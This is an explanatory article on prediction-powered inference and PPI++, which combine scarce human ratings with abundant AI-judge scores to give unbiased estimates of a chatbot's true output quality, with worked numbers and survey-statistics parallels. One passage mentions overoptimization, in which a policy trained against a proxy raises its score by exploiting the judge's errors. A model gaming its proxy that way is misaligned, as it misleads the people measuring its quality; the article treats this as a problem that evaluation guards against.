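# Prediction-powered inference: estimating true output quality from many proxy scores and few human labels

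## The quantity to estimate and the two kinds of data

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for estimating an average when trusted measurements are scarce and predictions of them are plentiful but may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with examples from proteomics, astronomy and ecology. Evaluating language models poses the same problem, since people can rate a few hundred outputs while a program can score all of them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists average human ratings of model outputs among the method's typical targets.

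Suppose a team developing a chatbot has collected 10,000 of its outputs, each answering a different prompt, and an AI judge has scored every output from 0 to 100. The team can afford 200 human ratings on the same scale. It wants to know the average rating humans would give the current chatbot's outputs.

The human rating of an output is its *gold label*, Y. It is the trusted but expensive measurement whose average the team wants to estimate. The automatic score of the same output is its *proxy score*, F, which usually comes from an AI judge or a reward model. An AI judge is a language model that receives the prompt, the output and a scoring guide, and returns a grade. A reward model is a network trained on human ratings or preferences to produce a number directly, usually so that another model can learn from it. The statistics are the same whichever one supplies F.

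The *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model the team is evaluating, at a given stage of training. Last week's version of the chatbot and today's are two policies, each with its own average to estimate. The target is the mean of Y over everything the policy would produce for prompts of this kind, and the 10,000 collected outputs are only a sample of that. If the team picks its 200 outputs to label from the 10,000, it has a labelled sample of n = 200 outputs with both Y and F, and a scored pool of N = 9,800 with only F.

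Human ratings are limited to 200 because of their price. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which deals with hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost about 8.3 cents and a language model's about 0.1 cent. At 8.3 cents each, the team could have all 10,000 outputs rated by hand for $830 and would hardly need a proxy. But expert ratings can cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At that rate, if each rating took 15 minutes, 200 ratings would cost $25,000 and 10,000 would cost $1.25 million.

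### What 200 human ratings give

The simplest method is to ignore the judge and average the 200 gold labels. This *labels-only estimate* has no bias if the team drew the outputs at random. *Bias* is the gap between the truth and a procedure's average result over many repetitions. Some random draws of 200 outputs give estimates that are too high and others give estimates that are too low, but these errors average out to zero over many draws.

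The team draws only one sample, though, and how far its estimate is likely to be from the true average depends on how much the ratings differ from output to output. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. If half the outputs deserved a 40 and half an 80, the mean would be 60, every rating would be 20 points away from it, and the variance would be 400. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 20. As Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *No Free Lunch*, the variance of the labels-only estimate is the variance of a single label divided by n, so 400/200 = 2. Its square root, about 1.4 points, is the *standard error*, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average.

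A *95% confidence interval* turns this into a range. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for model evaluations, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the 200 ratings average 61, the interval runs from about 58.2 to 63.8. The 95% describes the procedure, not this particular interval. If the team repeated the exercise many times with fresh outputs, about 95 in every 100 of its intervals would contain the true average. The factor 1.96 assumes a reasonably large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulations with 100 right-or-wrong answers, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

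A margin of 2.8 points either way is too wide for many purposes. If a week of training raised quality by two points, the team could easily miss it. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) starts from the same complaint, that small labelled sets cannot separate real improvements from noise. More labels help slowly, because n sits under a square root:

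standard error = standard deviation / √n

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. The team would need 800 labels to reduce it to 1.4 points and about 1,540 to reach one point.

Even this arithmetic assumes independent draws. If ratings for the same prompt tend to be alike, 200 outputs from 50 prompts, four per prompt, carry less information than 200 independent outputs. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error.

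### What 10,000 judge scores give

The judge's average over all 10,000 outputs has very little sampling error. If its scores also have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 20/100 = 0.2 and the margin is 0.4 points. But suppose the true average is 60 and the judge scores outputs 9.5 points too high on average. The team would then get an interval of roughly 69.1 to 69.9, which is very narrow but misses the true average. With a million outputs, the margin would shrink to 0.04 points, but the interval would still be centered around 69.5.

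The 9.5 points come from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), in which nine people and two small open-weight models scored the same 300 responses from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 9.5 points above the humans, and LLaMA-3-8B averaged 23 points above them. Both models scored very consistently. LLaMA-3-8B scored every response three times and gave the same score each time for 97.3% of them, so a team that checked only for repeatability would have missed the gap between its scores and the humans'.

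These were small judges grading the output of a very weak model. A stronger judge may well do better, but bias does not disappear with size. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four providers, including several of Anthropic's Claude models, grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The harshest and the most lenient judge differed by 219 points on average, so whatever the correct scores are, at least one of the two is off by at least about 110 points on average.

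How much the judge's bias matters depends on how many human ratings the team could collect instead. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the judge's bias is 9.5 points, the average of five human ratings has a smaller typical error (8.9 points) than the judge's average over 10,000 outputs. If the bias is one point, it would take 400 human ratings to match the judge. The team can't tell how large the bias is from the judge's scores alone, so it needs gold labels.

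Nor can it measure the bias once and subtract the same number ever after. The clearest demonstration is the case where a judge only marks answers correct or incorrect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge that passes 30% of the incorrect answers and fails 10% of the correct ones. If a share θ of the answers is truly correct, the share the judge passes is, on average, 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ). That gives:

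| Truly correct | Passed by the judge | Bias (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 48% | +18 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row, but the bias changes size and then sign as the answers get better. A policy that improved from 50% to 90% correct would appear to have gained 24 points instead of 40. Fiedler (2026) writes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that reporting such raw figures "without correction or confidence intervals has become common practice".

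The error rates can also change. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge gave outputs from GPT models an average of 3.85 where human raters gave 3.52, and outputs from Claude models 3.56 where humans gave 3.40. The judge's average was too high for both families, but by about twice as much for GPT. A judge's bias therefore depends on the policy it is scoring.

Estimating true quality matters when a team trains a model against the proxy, because training directly raises the proxy score. A rising average may reflect better outputs or outputs that exploit the judge's mistakes (overoptimization), and the team cannot tell which from the proxy scores alone. The policy also keeps changing, so the team has to estimate true quality again at each stage, with a small number of human ratings each time.

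### Correlation is not the absence of bias

A judge's correlation with human labels doesn't measure the bias in its average score. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Teams often defend a raw judge average by saying that the judge agrees with humans, but they have usually measured only some form of correlation. Suppose three outputs have gold labels of 40, 60 and 80. A judge that scores them 55, 75 and 95 has a correlation of 1 with the humans and a bias of +15. If another judge scores them 70, 40 and 70, its correlation is zero, but it has no bias on these three outputs.

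A good correlation doesn't show whether a judge's average is right. In Sunkavalli's study, all 12 judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but their averages differed by up to 219 points.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how this can produce a false finding from real data. Six AI judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the human ratings, which many researchers would accept as validation. A standard test on the AI scores then found a difference between the topics that would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 tries. But scores from trained human raters on all 860 essays showed no significant difference. The judges had rated one topic about 0.15 points too high on a five-point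 scale and another 0.06 too low. With hundreds of essays, there was so little sampling noise that these small errors produced a statistically significant difference.

Correlation matters once a team has dealt with the bias, because it then determines how much the proxy scores can add to the human ratings. Sometimes they add very little. In *The RAT* (2026), an evaluation of systems that retrieve documents before answering, the researchers had 200 human-annotated samples and considered adding labels from gpt-4o-mini. The model accepted so many wrong answers as correct that even a large number of its labels could not replace a modest amount of human annotation.

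### What the correction takes for granted

PPI estimates the judge's bias from the 200 labelled outputs and subtracts it from the judge's average score over the scored pool. This correction has two requirements.

The team must draw the labelled outputs at random from the outputs it wants to know about. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the labelled sample and the scored pool come from the same distribution, and picking a random subset for labelling is the easiest way to make that true. Convenience samples break it. Suppose that a fifth of the outputs are long and deserve 40 on average, while the rest deserve 65, for a true mean of 60. If raters skip half of the long ones, the ratings that come back will average about 62.2, however many the team collects. Ignoring the judge is no way out of this. When the chance that an output gets a label depends on its unseen quality, Song and colleagues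 show, every method they consider gives a biased estimate, and the labels-only average is one of them. (Unequal chances are workable if the team sets them itself and corrects for them.)

A less obvious way to spoil the sample is to tune the judge on it. If an engineer adjusts the judge's instructions after seeing where it disagrees with the 200 ratings, the judge will make smaller errors on those outputs than on the other 9,800, and the team will underestimate the bias. Arawjo counts even informal tweaks as cheating and recommends tuning on a separate set.

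Second, the team must accept the gold label as its target. Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the truth, and assume that raters either agree or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed beforehand. Individual ratings can be noisy, because random errors in both directions average out and only widen the interval. But if the raters share a bias, such as preferring confident answers to accurate ones, the method will estimate the average of their biased ratings, and the interval will not reflect the bias.

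## Computing the combined estimate and its interval

Suppose the team instead asks its raters only whether each output is acceptable. Y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the judge's score F lies between 0 and 1. The labelled sample is still n = 200, and the scored pool is now another N = 10,000 outputs.

The raters accepted 66% of the labelled outputs. The judge's average score on those same outputs was 0.75, so it was too generous by 0.09. Its average over the pool was 0.78. If it is equally generous there, the true figure is about 0.78 − 0.09 = 0.69, and that is the PPI estimate:

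PPI estimate = average of F over the scored pool + average of (Y − F) over the labelled sample

The second term is the *rectifier*, here −0.09. (Angelopoulos and colleagues define it as F − Y and subtract it, which comes to the same thing.)

### Bias and variance

The proof that this estimate has no bias takes two lines. Write E for the average over many repetitions of the whole exercise, with fresh outputs each time:

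E[pool average of F] = E[F]

E[labelled average of (Y − F)] = E[Y] − E[F]

Adding the two lines cancels E[F] and leaves E[Y], the true average. The estimate is therefore right on average regardless of the quality of F, even if the judge assigns scores at random.

The cancellation requires E[F] to be the same in both lines. Random labelling makes the labelled outputs representative of the pool, but the judge also has to stay the same. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that providers often update their language models without notice. If the team scored the 200 labelled outputs in March and the pool in April, and the April version of the judge gives scores 0.05 higher on average, the estimate will be 0.05 too high. Labelling more outputs and scoring them with the March version would not remove this error.

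The variance is nearly as easy. The two averages come from different outputs, so their errors are independent and their variances add:

variance of the PPI estimate = Var(Y − F)/n + Var(F)/N

To get Var(Y − F), the team can simply take the 200 differences and compute their variance. It can also build it up from the parts. In the example the labels have a standard deviation of 0.474, the judge's scores have one of 0.30, and the correlation between them is 0.7. The *covariance*, Cov(Y, F), is the product of those three numbers, 0.0995. Then

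Var(Y − F) = Var(Y) + Var(F) − 2 Cov(Y, F) = 0.2247 + 0.0900 − 0.1991 = 0.1156

Dividing by 200 gives 0.000578, and the pool adds 0.09/10,000 = 0.000009. The square root of the sum is a standard error of about 0.024, so the 95% interval runs from 0.643 to 0.737. The labels alone give 0.66, with a standard error of 0.034 and an interval from 0.594 to 0.726.

Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 differences. With a pool of 1,000 outputs the standard error would be 0.026, and with a million it would still be 0.024, so there is little point in scoring more than a few thousand outputs with the judge.

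The gain in precision depends on having a human rating and a judge score for the same outputs. If the team compared human ratings of one set of 200 with judge scores of a different 200, the covariance term would be zero and the standard error would be 0.040, larger than with human ratings alone.

Survey statisticians call this formula the *difference estimator* and usually credit it to Cassel, Särndal and Wretman (1976). In the survey version of the problem, a statistical office might have tax and address records for every household but be able to interview only a few thousand. It predicts each household's answer from the records, adds up the predictions, and corrects the total using the prediction errors among the households it interviewed. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) restates the 1976 formula and its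 main advantage, which is that it is unbiased regardless of how good the predictions are. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) traces this use of auxiliary records to work by Cochran in 1942.

The only real difference between the two settings is that the office wants the total for a fixed list of households and has a prediction for every one. The average prediction is therefore a known number, and the Var(F)/N term disappears. Mozer gives the variance in that case as Var(Y − F)/n multiplied by one minus the share of the population in the sample. If the chatbot team cared only about these 10,200 outputs, its standard error would be 0.0238 instead of 0.0242. The team cares about everything the policy would produce, so the PPI version is the right one, though the choice hardly matters with a pool this large.

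### The same estimate as a control variate

The three averages can also be combined as 0.66 + (0.78 − 0.75) = 0.69. This version starts from the average human rating and uses the judge's scores to correct for chance differences between the labelled sample and the pool. The judge's average score was 0.03 lower on the 200 labelled outputs than on the pool. Since its scores tend to rise and fall with human ratings, the labelled outputs are probably slightly worse than typical, and 0.66 is probably slightly low. Adding 0.03 compensates for this.

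In computer simulation, this trick is called *control variates*, and Song and colleagues describe PPI in these terms. A control variate is a quantity whose true mean is known and whose random errors are correlated with those in the estimate of interest. Here it is the gap between the judge's two averages. The true mean of the gap is zero, so adding it to the labels-only estimate cancels part of the sampling noise without introducing bias.

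Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) brought control variates to language evaluation five years before PPI, in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. Their proxies were older automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a text by its overlap in wording with a reference answer. They standardized the metric to mean zero and variance one over all the outputs, subtracted a multiple of it from each human judgment, and averaged the results. They also proved that, given the variances and the correlation, no other unbiased estimator built from the same judgments and metric scores has a lower worst-case variance.

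They tested it on summarization and question-answering systems, using 10,000 human judgments, and it saved only 7–13% of the labelling cost. For one of the question-answering systems, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgments of individual answers was only 0.31, and the human judgments were noisy. Because of the optimality proof, no other way of combining the same numbers would have done much better, so larger savings would require a better metric or less noisy ratings.

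### When the judge makes the estimate worse

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose the judge's scores had the same spread as before but a correlation of only 0.2 with the human ratings. Then Var(Y − F) would be 0.258, and the PPI estimate would have a standard error of 0.036. The standard error from the labels alone is 0.034, so the 10,200 judge scores the team paid for would have made its estimate less precise.

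From the variance difference that Song and colleagues work out, PPI beats the labels-only estimate when

(1 + n/N) × Var(F) < 2 × Cov(Y, F)

In the example, that requires a correlation above 0.32. But the threshold depends on how spread out the scores are, so a good correlation is not enough by itself. In a simulation in *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) drew gold labels with a variance of 1 and made proxy scores by adding random noise to them. When the noise also has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.71. But Y − F is then pure noise with a variance of 1, the same as the labels, so PPI gains nothing. In the chatbot example, a slightly lower correlation cut the variance almost in half because the judge's scores were less spread out than the labels.

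In an extreme case, the judge scores from 0 to 100 while the labels run from 0 to 1. Without rescaling, the PPI estimate is 78 + (0.66 − 75) = 3.66, although the true value can't exceed 1. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error of 2.1 makes it useless.

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) estimated how well seven protein language models predict the laboratory-measured fitness of mutated proteins, using another protein model as the proxy. With these real data too, the PPI estimate was less accurate than the one from laboratory measurements alone.

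### Power tuning

The remedy is to multiply the judge's contribution by a factor λ:

estimate = average of Y over the labelled sample + λ × (pool average of F − labelled average of F)

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic call this *power tuning*, and the resulting method PPI++. The bracket averages to zero over repetitions, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ the team fixes in advance. Its variance is

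Var(Y)/n − 2λ × Cov(Y, F)/n + λ² × Var(F) × (1/n + 1/N)

The first term is the variance of the labels-only estimate. The second is the noise that the judge's scores cancel, and the third is the noise they bring with them. As λ grows, the benefit grows in proportion to λ and the cost in proportion to λ², so a little of the judge always helps if the covariance is positive, and too much always hurts. To find the best value, set the derivative with respect to λ to zero:

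−2 Cov(Y, F)/n + 2λ × Var(F) × (1/n + 1/N) = 0

Solving for λ gives

best λ = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(F))

and putting that back into the variance gives

smallest variance = (Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

where ρ is the correlation between Y and F. The spread of the judge's scores has dropped out, so with the best λ only the correlation and the sample sizes matter.

For the chatbot team, the best λ is 0.0995/(1.02 × 0.09) = 1.08. The estimate becomes 0.66 + 1.08 × 0.03, which is about 0.693. Other values of λ would have given:

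| λ | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (labels only) | 0.660 | 0.0335 | 0.594 to 0.726 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.0272 | 0.622 to 0.728 |
| 1 (plain PPI) | 0.690 | 0.0242 | 0.643 to 0.737 |
| 1.08 (power-tuned) | 0.693 | 0.0242 | 0.645 to 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.0311 | 0.659 to 0.781 |

Tuning gains almost nothing here because plain PPI was already close to the best choice. The table also shows that λ doesn't need to be precise. The variance is a parabola in λ that returns to the labels-only value at twice the best λ, here 2.17, so any λ between 0 and 2.17 improves on ignoring the judge. For the same reason, plain PPI beats the labels-only estimate exactly when the best λ is more than one half.

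With the earlier weak judge, whose correlation was 0.2, the best λ is 0.31. This lowers the standard error slightly, from 0.0335 to 0.0329, whereas plain PPI increased it. In the simulation with equal noise, a λ of about one half halves the variance, while plain PPI gained nothing. If the scores run from 0 to 100, λ is 0.0108 and the estimate is still 0.693, so the team does not have to worry about the judge's scale. In the protein test, power tuning turned PPI's loss into a gain equivalent to having about 50% more laboratory measurements.

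The estimate ignores the judge's scores when λ is 0, and corrects them for bias without rescaling them when λ is 1. A λ above 1 means that the judge's scores understate differences in quality. In the example, outputs whose judge scores differ by 0.10 differ by about 0.11 in average human acceptance, so the gap of 0.03 between the judge's two averages corresponds to a slightly larger gap in quality.

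A negative λ means that higher scores go with lower quality. Suppose the judge scores the severity of the flaws it finds, and its scores average 0.22 over the pool and 0.25 over the labelled sample. With a correlation of −0.7, the best λ is −1.08, and the estimate is 0.66 − 1.08 × (0.22 − 0.25), again 0.693. Song and colleagues and Boyeau and colleagues both describe λ as lying between 0 and 1, but Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic note that estimating a mean needs no such limit. The limit would make almost no difference in the table above, but with the flaw-finding judge it would set λ to 0, and the estimate would ignore an informative proxy.

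The team doesn't know the true covariance, so it has to estimate λ. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic take the covariance from the 200 labelled outputs and the variance of F from all 10,200 scores, and put both into the formula. The interval then follows as before:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(Var(Y − λF)/n + λ² × Var(F)/N)

Estimating λ from the same labels introduces a small error, which matters mainly when there are very few labels. Choosing λ by hand after seeing the results would be worse, because the estimates in the table range from 0.66 to 0.72 and a team could pick the λ that gave the estimate it preferred.

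### The same λ in surveys and missing data

The best-fitting straight line for predicting the 200 human ratings from the judge's scores has a slope of Cov(Y, F)/Var(F), or 1.106. This is the best λ without the factor 1 + n/N. Survey statisticians have long used this slope in the *generalized regression estimator*, or GREG, which adjusts a sample average by the slope times the gap between the population and sample averages of an auxiliary variable. According to Mozer, GREG and PPI++ are the same formula.

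Mozer's best λ is the plain slope, though, while the one in *PPI++* has the extra factor. Both are correct, because Mozer's pool includes the labelled outputs and the pool in *PPI++* doesn't. The judge's average over all 10,200 outputs is 0.7794, which is slightly closer than 0.78 to its average of 0.75 on the labelled outputs. The larger λ makes up for the smaller gap, and 0.66 + 1.106 × 0.0294 is again 0.693. A team can use either convention as long as it doesn't mix them. Song and colleagues find that when the labels are a random subset, the choice has no effect on bias and almost none on variance, and that with the best λ it makes no difference in large samples.

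In most survey work, the statistician fits the prediction model to the sample. This complicates the theory, for the same reason that a team shouldn't tune its judge on the labelled outputs. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) therefore uses the difference estimator with a fixed prediction rule as an ideal benchmark, which surveys usually can't attain. A team with an off-the-shelf judge has such a fixed rule, though it still has to estimate λ.

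Biostatisticians arrived at the same idea by treating the absent labels as *missing data*. The team has 10,200 outputs, and 10,000 of them are missing a human rating. *Augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), which Robins, Rotnitzky and others developed in the 1990s, starts with a predicted value for every case. It then adds the prediction errors of the observed cases, dividing each error by that case's chance of being observed. If an output had a 2% chance of being labeled, its error is multiplied by 50 so that it represents 50 outputs.

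If every output had the same chance of being labelled, the missing-data estimate is the judge's average over all 10,200 outputs plus the rectifier, or 0.7794 − 0.09 = 0.689. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that this is PPI++ with λ fixed at 1/(1 + n/N), here 0.98. The missing-data version also allows unequal chances, which are useful when some outputs are more worth labelling than others.

The ideal proxy gives each output the average rating that humans would give to outputs with the same features. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that if F matches this ideal, up to a constant multiple, PPI++ reaches the lowest variance that any estimator can have in large samples without further assumptions. If F is a worse proxy, the estimate can still be made more precise, but only by finding a better F.

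### Several proxies at once

Teams often have more than one proxy score, perhaps one from an AI judge and one from a reward model. They can give each score its own λ. The best values are the coefficients from a regression of Y on all the scores, divided by 1 + n/N as before. In the formula for the smallest variance, ρ² is replaced by R², the share of the variance in human ratings that the proxies together account for.

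A second proxy adds more when it captures variation in the human ratings that the first one misses. Suppose the reward model has a correlation of 0.5 with the human ratings. If its correlation with the judge is also 0.5, R² rises only from 0.49 to 0.52 and the standard error falls from 0.0242 to 0.0235. If the reward model is uncorrelated with the judge, R² rises to 0.74 and the standard error falls to 0.0176. Two judges built on the same language model are likely to be closer to the first case.

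Survey statisticians have had a version of this method for decades. Särndal, Swensson and Wretman (1988), in *The Weighted Residual Technique for Estimating the Variance*, set out the generalized regression estimator for any number of auxiliary variables. They assumed only that the regression predicted the answers well, not that it was a true description of the population. They also considered finding strong auxiliary variables more important than optimizing how the regression weights the observations. That is sound advice here too, where it favors improving the judge over using a more complex estimator.

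The simple regression needs every proxy score for every output in the pool, which is wasteful if one of the judges is expensive. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) considers a cascade, in which humans rate a few outputs, a strong judge scores more of them, and a cheap judge scores a great many. The cheap judge's scores make the estimate of the strong judge's average more precise, and the strong judge's scores do the same for the human average. The paper's own method is more general. It uses the price of each combination of scores, along with the variances and correlations, to calculate how many outputs should get each combination and how much weight each score should have.

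Cowen-Breen and colleagues found that this gave lower error than the existing methods for the same budget in three language-model evaluation settings. The method relied mostly on cheap judges when the budget was small and brought in expensive ones as it grew. The team needs at least rough estimates of the correlations beforehand, from earlier data or a small first batch.

### How much of PPI is new

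Mozer argues that the core of PPI is classical survey statistics under another name. She writes that PPI and the difference estimator are identical for a mean, and that PPI's main guarantee, valid results however bad the predictions are, is the defining property of what survey statisticians call *model-assisted estimation*. She adds that, to her knowledge, the PPI literature does not fully acknowledge this.

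She is clearly right about the algebra but only partly right about the acknowledgement. The original PPI paper says that its estimator for a mean "is the difference estimator" and cites the survey literature. *PPI++* gives survey methods less credit, describing them as limited to simple quantities and saying that they "do not use machine learning". That was already out of date in 2023. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* cites survey estimators assisted by regression trees from 2019 and by random forests from 2023.

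Mozer does credit PPI with several additions. First, it treats λ as a setting in its own right. Survey statisticians computed the same number as a by-product of fitting a regression and rarely discussed it, but it gives a quick indication of whether the predictions are helping. Second, PPI offers a convenient way to handle predictors trained on the labelled sample itself. The team splits the labels into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others. Third, PPI came with an easy-to-use Python package, ppi_py, while the survey tools are scattered over many specialized packages. Finally, PPI extends the correction from means and totals to a much wider range of targets.

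### Win rates, medians and rankings

Some of those targets are still means. One example is the new policy's *win rate* against the old policy. Raters see an answer from each policy to the same prompt, and Y is 1 if they prefer the new policy's answer. The win rate is the average of Y. If F is the judge's estimate of the chance that a human would prefer the new answer, everything above applies unchanged. With the same numbers as before, the new policy would win about 69% of comparisons.

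A median can be estimated using averages, because the share of outputs rated at or below a threshold is itself an average. Suppose the ratings run from 0 to 100 and the team wants to know whether the median human rating is above 60. The judge gives 30% of the pool a score of 60 or less. On the labelled sample, the judge scores 33% of outputs at 60 or less, and humans score 48% of them that low. The corrected share is 30 + (48 − 33) = 45%. This is less than half, so the estimated median is above 60. Repeating the calculation at other thresholds locates the median, and the same procedure works for other percentiles, such as the rating that the worst tenth of outputs fall below.

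The general recipe is to correct a *loss function*, a measure of how badly a candidate answer fits the data. Many statistical estimates are the value that makes some average loss as small as possible. The mean, for instance, is the value with the smallest average squared distance to the ratings. PPI++ minimizes a corrected version:

corrected loss = labelled loss using Y + λ × (pool loss using F − labelled loss using F)

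This has the same form as the estimate for a mean and works for the same reason. The bracket averages to zero for every candidate answer, so the corrected loss is right on average. When the loss is squared distance, minimizing the corrected loss gives exactly the power-tuned estimate above.

The original PPI paper tested candidate values one at a time and kept those the data did not rule out. That is manageable for a single number such as a median, but Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic call it essentially impossible for regressions with more than two or three unknowns. *PPI++* instead finds the minimum directly and then puts error bars around it.

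Ranking many models from pairwise votes needs the faster method. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each language model a strength and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), so equal strengths give 50% and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Fitting the strengths to a set of votes is a form of logistic regression, with one unknown for every model but the first, whose strength is set to zero. To apply PPI++, the team adds the judge's votes on the many comparisons that no human has seen, and corrects them using the comparisons that have both a human vote and a judge vote. Keeping λ between 0 and 1 helps here, because outside that range the corrected loss may no longer have a single lowest point.

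Boyeau and colleagues tried this on 16,000 human votes between 20 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They kept a small number of votes, hid the rest, and used gpt-4o-mini to judge all the comparisons. To estimate the models' strengths as precisely as PPI++ did, a method using only human votes would have needed 20–25% more of those votes. With other judges, the figure ranged from 20% to 35%.

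## How much precision a proxy buys

A convenient way to state what the judge's scores are worth is the *effective sample size*, the number of gold labels that would give the same precision without the judge. Setting the labels-only variance equal to the power-tuned variance and solving for the number of labels gives

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/T))

where T = n + N counts every output with a judge score, labelled or not. (Arawjo gives the same formula but writes N for this total.)

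The chatbot team has 200 labels, 10,200 scored outputs and a correlation of 0.7, so ρ² is 0.49 and the effective sample size is 385. The judge's scores are worth another 185 human ratings. At 8.3 cents each, those ratings would cost about $15, hardly more than the $10 for scoring 10,200 outputs at 0.1 cent each. At $125 each, the price of 15 minutes of an oncologist's time, they would cost about $23,000.

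With a very large pool, n/T is close to zero and the judge simply multiplies the number of labels by 1/(1 − ρ²):

| ρ² | Correlation | Multiplier | What 200 labels are worth | Interval narrower by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 250 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 1.67 | 333 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 2.5 | 500 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 5 | 1,000 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 2,000 | 68% |

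A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the human ratings accounts for only a quarter of the variance in those ratings, because that share is the square of the correlation. The uncertainty from the other three quarters still depends on the number of human labels. With this judge, the team's 200 labels would give the same precision as 267 labels alone, and its interval would be 13% narrower. Sunkavalli's 12 essay judges, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, would multiply the effective number of labels by 1.28 to 1.46. Halving the number of labels needed for the same precision requires a correlation of about 0.71.

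Most of the gain in precision comes at high correlations. Improving the judge's correlation with human labels from 0.5 to 0.6 would give the team the equivalent of 46 more labels, while improving it from 0.9 to 0.95 would give the equivalent of about 1,000 more.

Getting the full benefit of a very good judge also takes a larger pool. With 200 labels and only 2,000 other outputs, the multiplier at ρ² = 0.4 is 1.57, close to the 1.67 in the table, but at ρ² = 0.9 it is 5.5 instead of 10. A very good judge cancels nearly all the noise in the labelled sample, so the pool's sampling error makes up much of the remaining error.

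### Which correlation counts

The formula uses the correlation across individual outputs of the policy being evaluated. The correlation across systems, which compares each system's average score with its average human rating, can be much higher. Chaganty and colleagues found that ROUGE scores correlated well with human judgment across question-answering systems. Yet the correlation of 0.31 reported earlier for one system's individual answers gives a multiplier of only 1.11.

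The correlation was low because ROUGE gave low scores to many good answers as well as to bad ones. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 56% were correct but had a ROUGE score below 0.5, often because they used different words from the reference answer. Only 1.3% were incorrect with a score above 0.5. A low score was therefore a poor indicator of quality, and most answers had low scores.

The correlation also measures only straight-line relationships. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) constructs a proxy that is high for both very good and very bad cases and low for average ones. The proxy is informative, but its correlation with quality is zero, so power tuning sets λ to 0 and gains nothing. The correlation becomes positive if the analyst uses the proxy only for cases where a known feature is above a threshold, in both the labelled sample and the pool. In their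 example, this lowers the variance by up to 16%. A plot of gold labels against proxy scores would show such a pattern.

### Noise in the human ratings

Even a perfect judge may save few labels if the raters disagree with each other. Chaganty and colleagues split the variance of human ratings into real differences in quality between outputs and disagreement between raters about the same output. A judge can predict only the differences in quality. If γ is the variance from disagreement divided by the variance in quality, and ρ is now the judge's correlation with the average opinion of many raters, then with a large pool

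multiplier = (1 + γ) / (1 + γ − ρ²)

For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was about 1. At that value, a judge that matched average opinion perfectly would have a multiplier of 2, and one with a correlation of 0.7 with average opinion would have a multiplier of only 1.32.

Rater noise and an imperfect metric both lowered their measured multipliers, which ranged from 1.08 to 1.15 (the 7–13% savings mentioned earlier). They estimated that removing the noise would have raised the multipliers to between 1.42 and 1.69, and that a perfect metric would have raised them to between 2.38 and 7.25. The figures for the perfect metric are probably too optimistic, because its stand-in was the average of each output's two or three ratings, which includes the rating it is supposed to predict.

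One remedy is to give raters a better task. When raters corrected a summary instead of grading it from 1 to 3, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. For one summarization system, this raised the multiplier from 1.06 to 1.15. Correction also raised the cost per summary from about $0.15 to $0.40, and it changed the quantity being estimated from an opinion about quality to the amount of editing needed.

AI judges usually do better than ROUGE, but rater noise limits them in the same way. A team that finds a disappointing correlation should therefore check how well its raters agree with each other before blaming the judge.

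### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the required number of labels by more than half.

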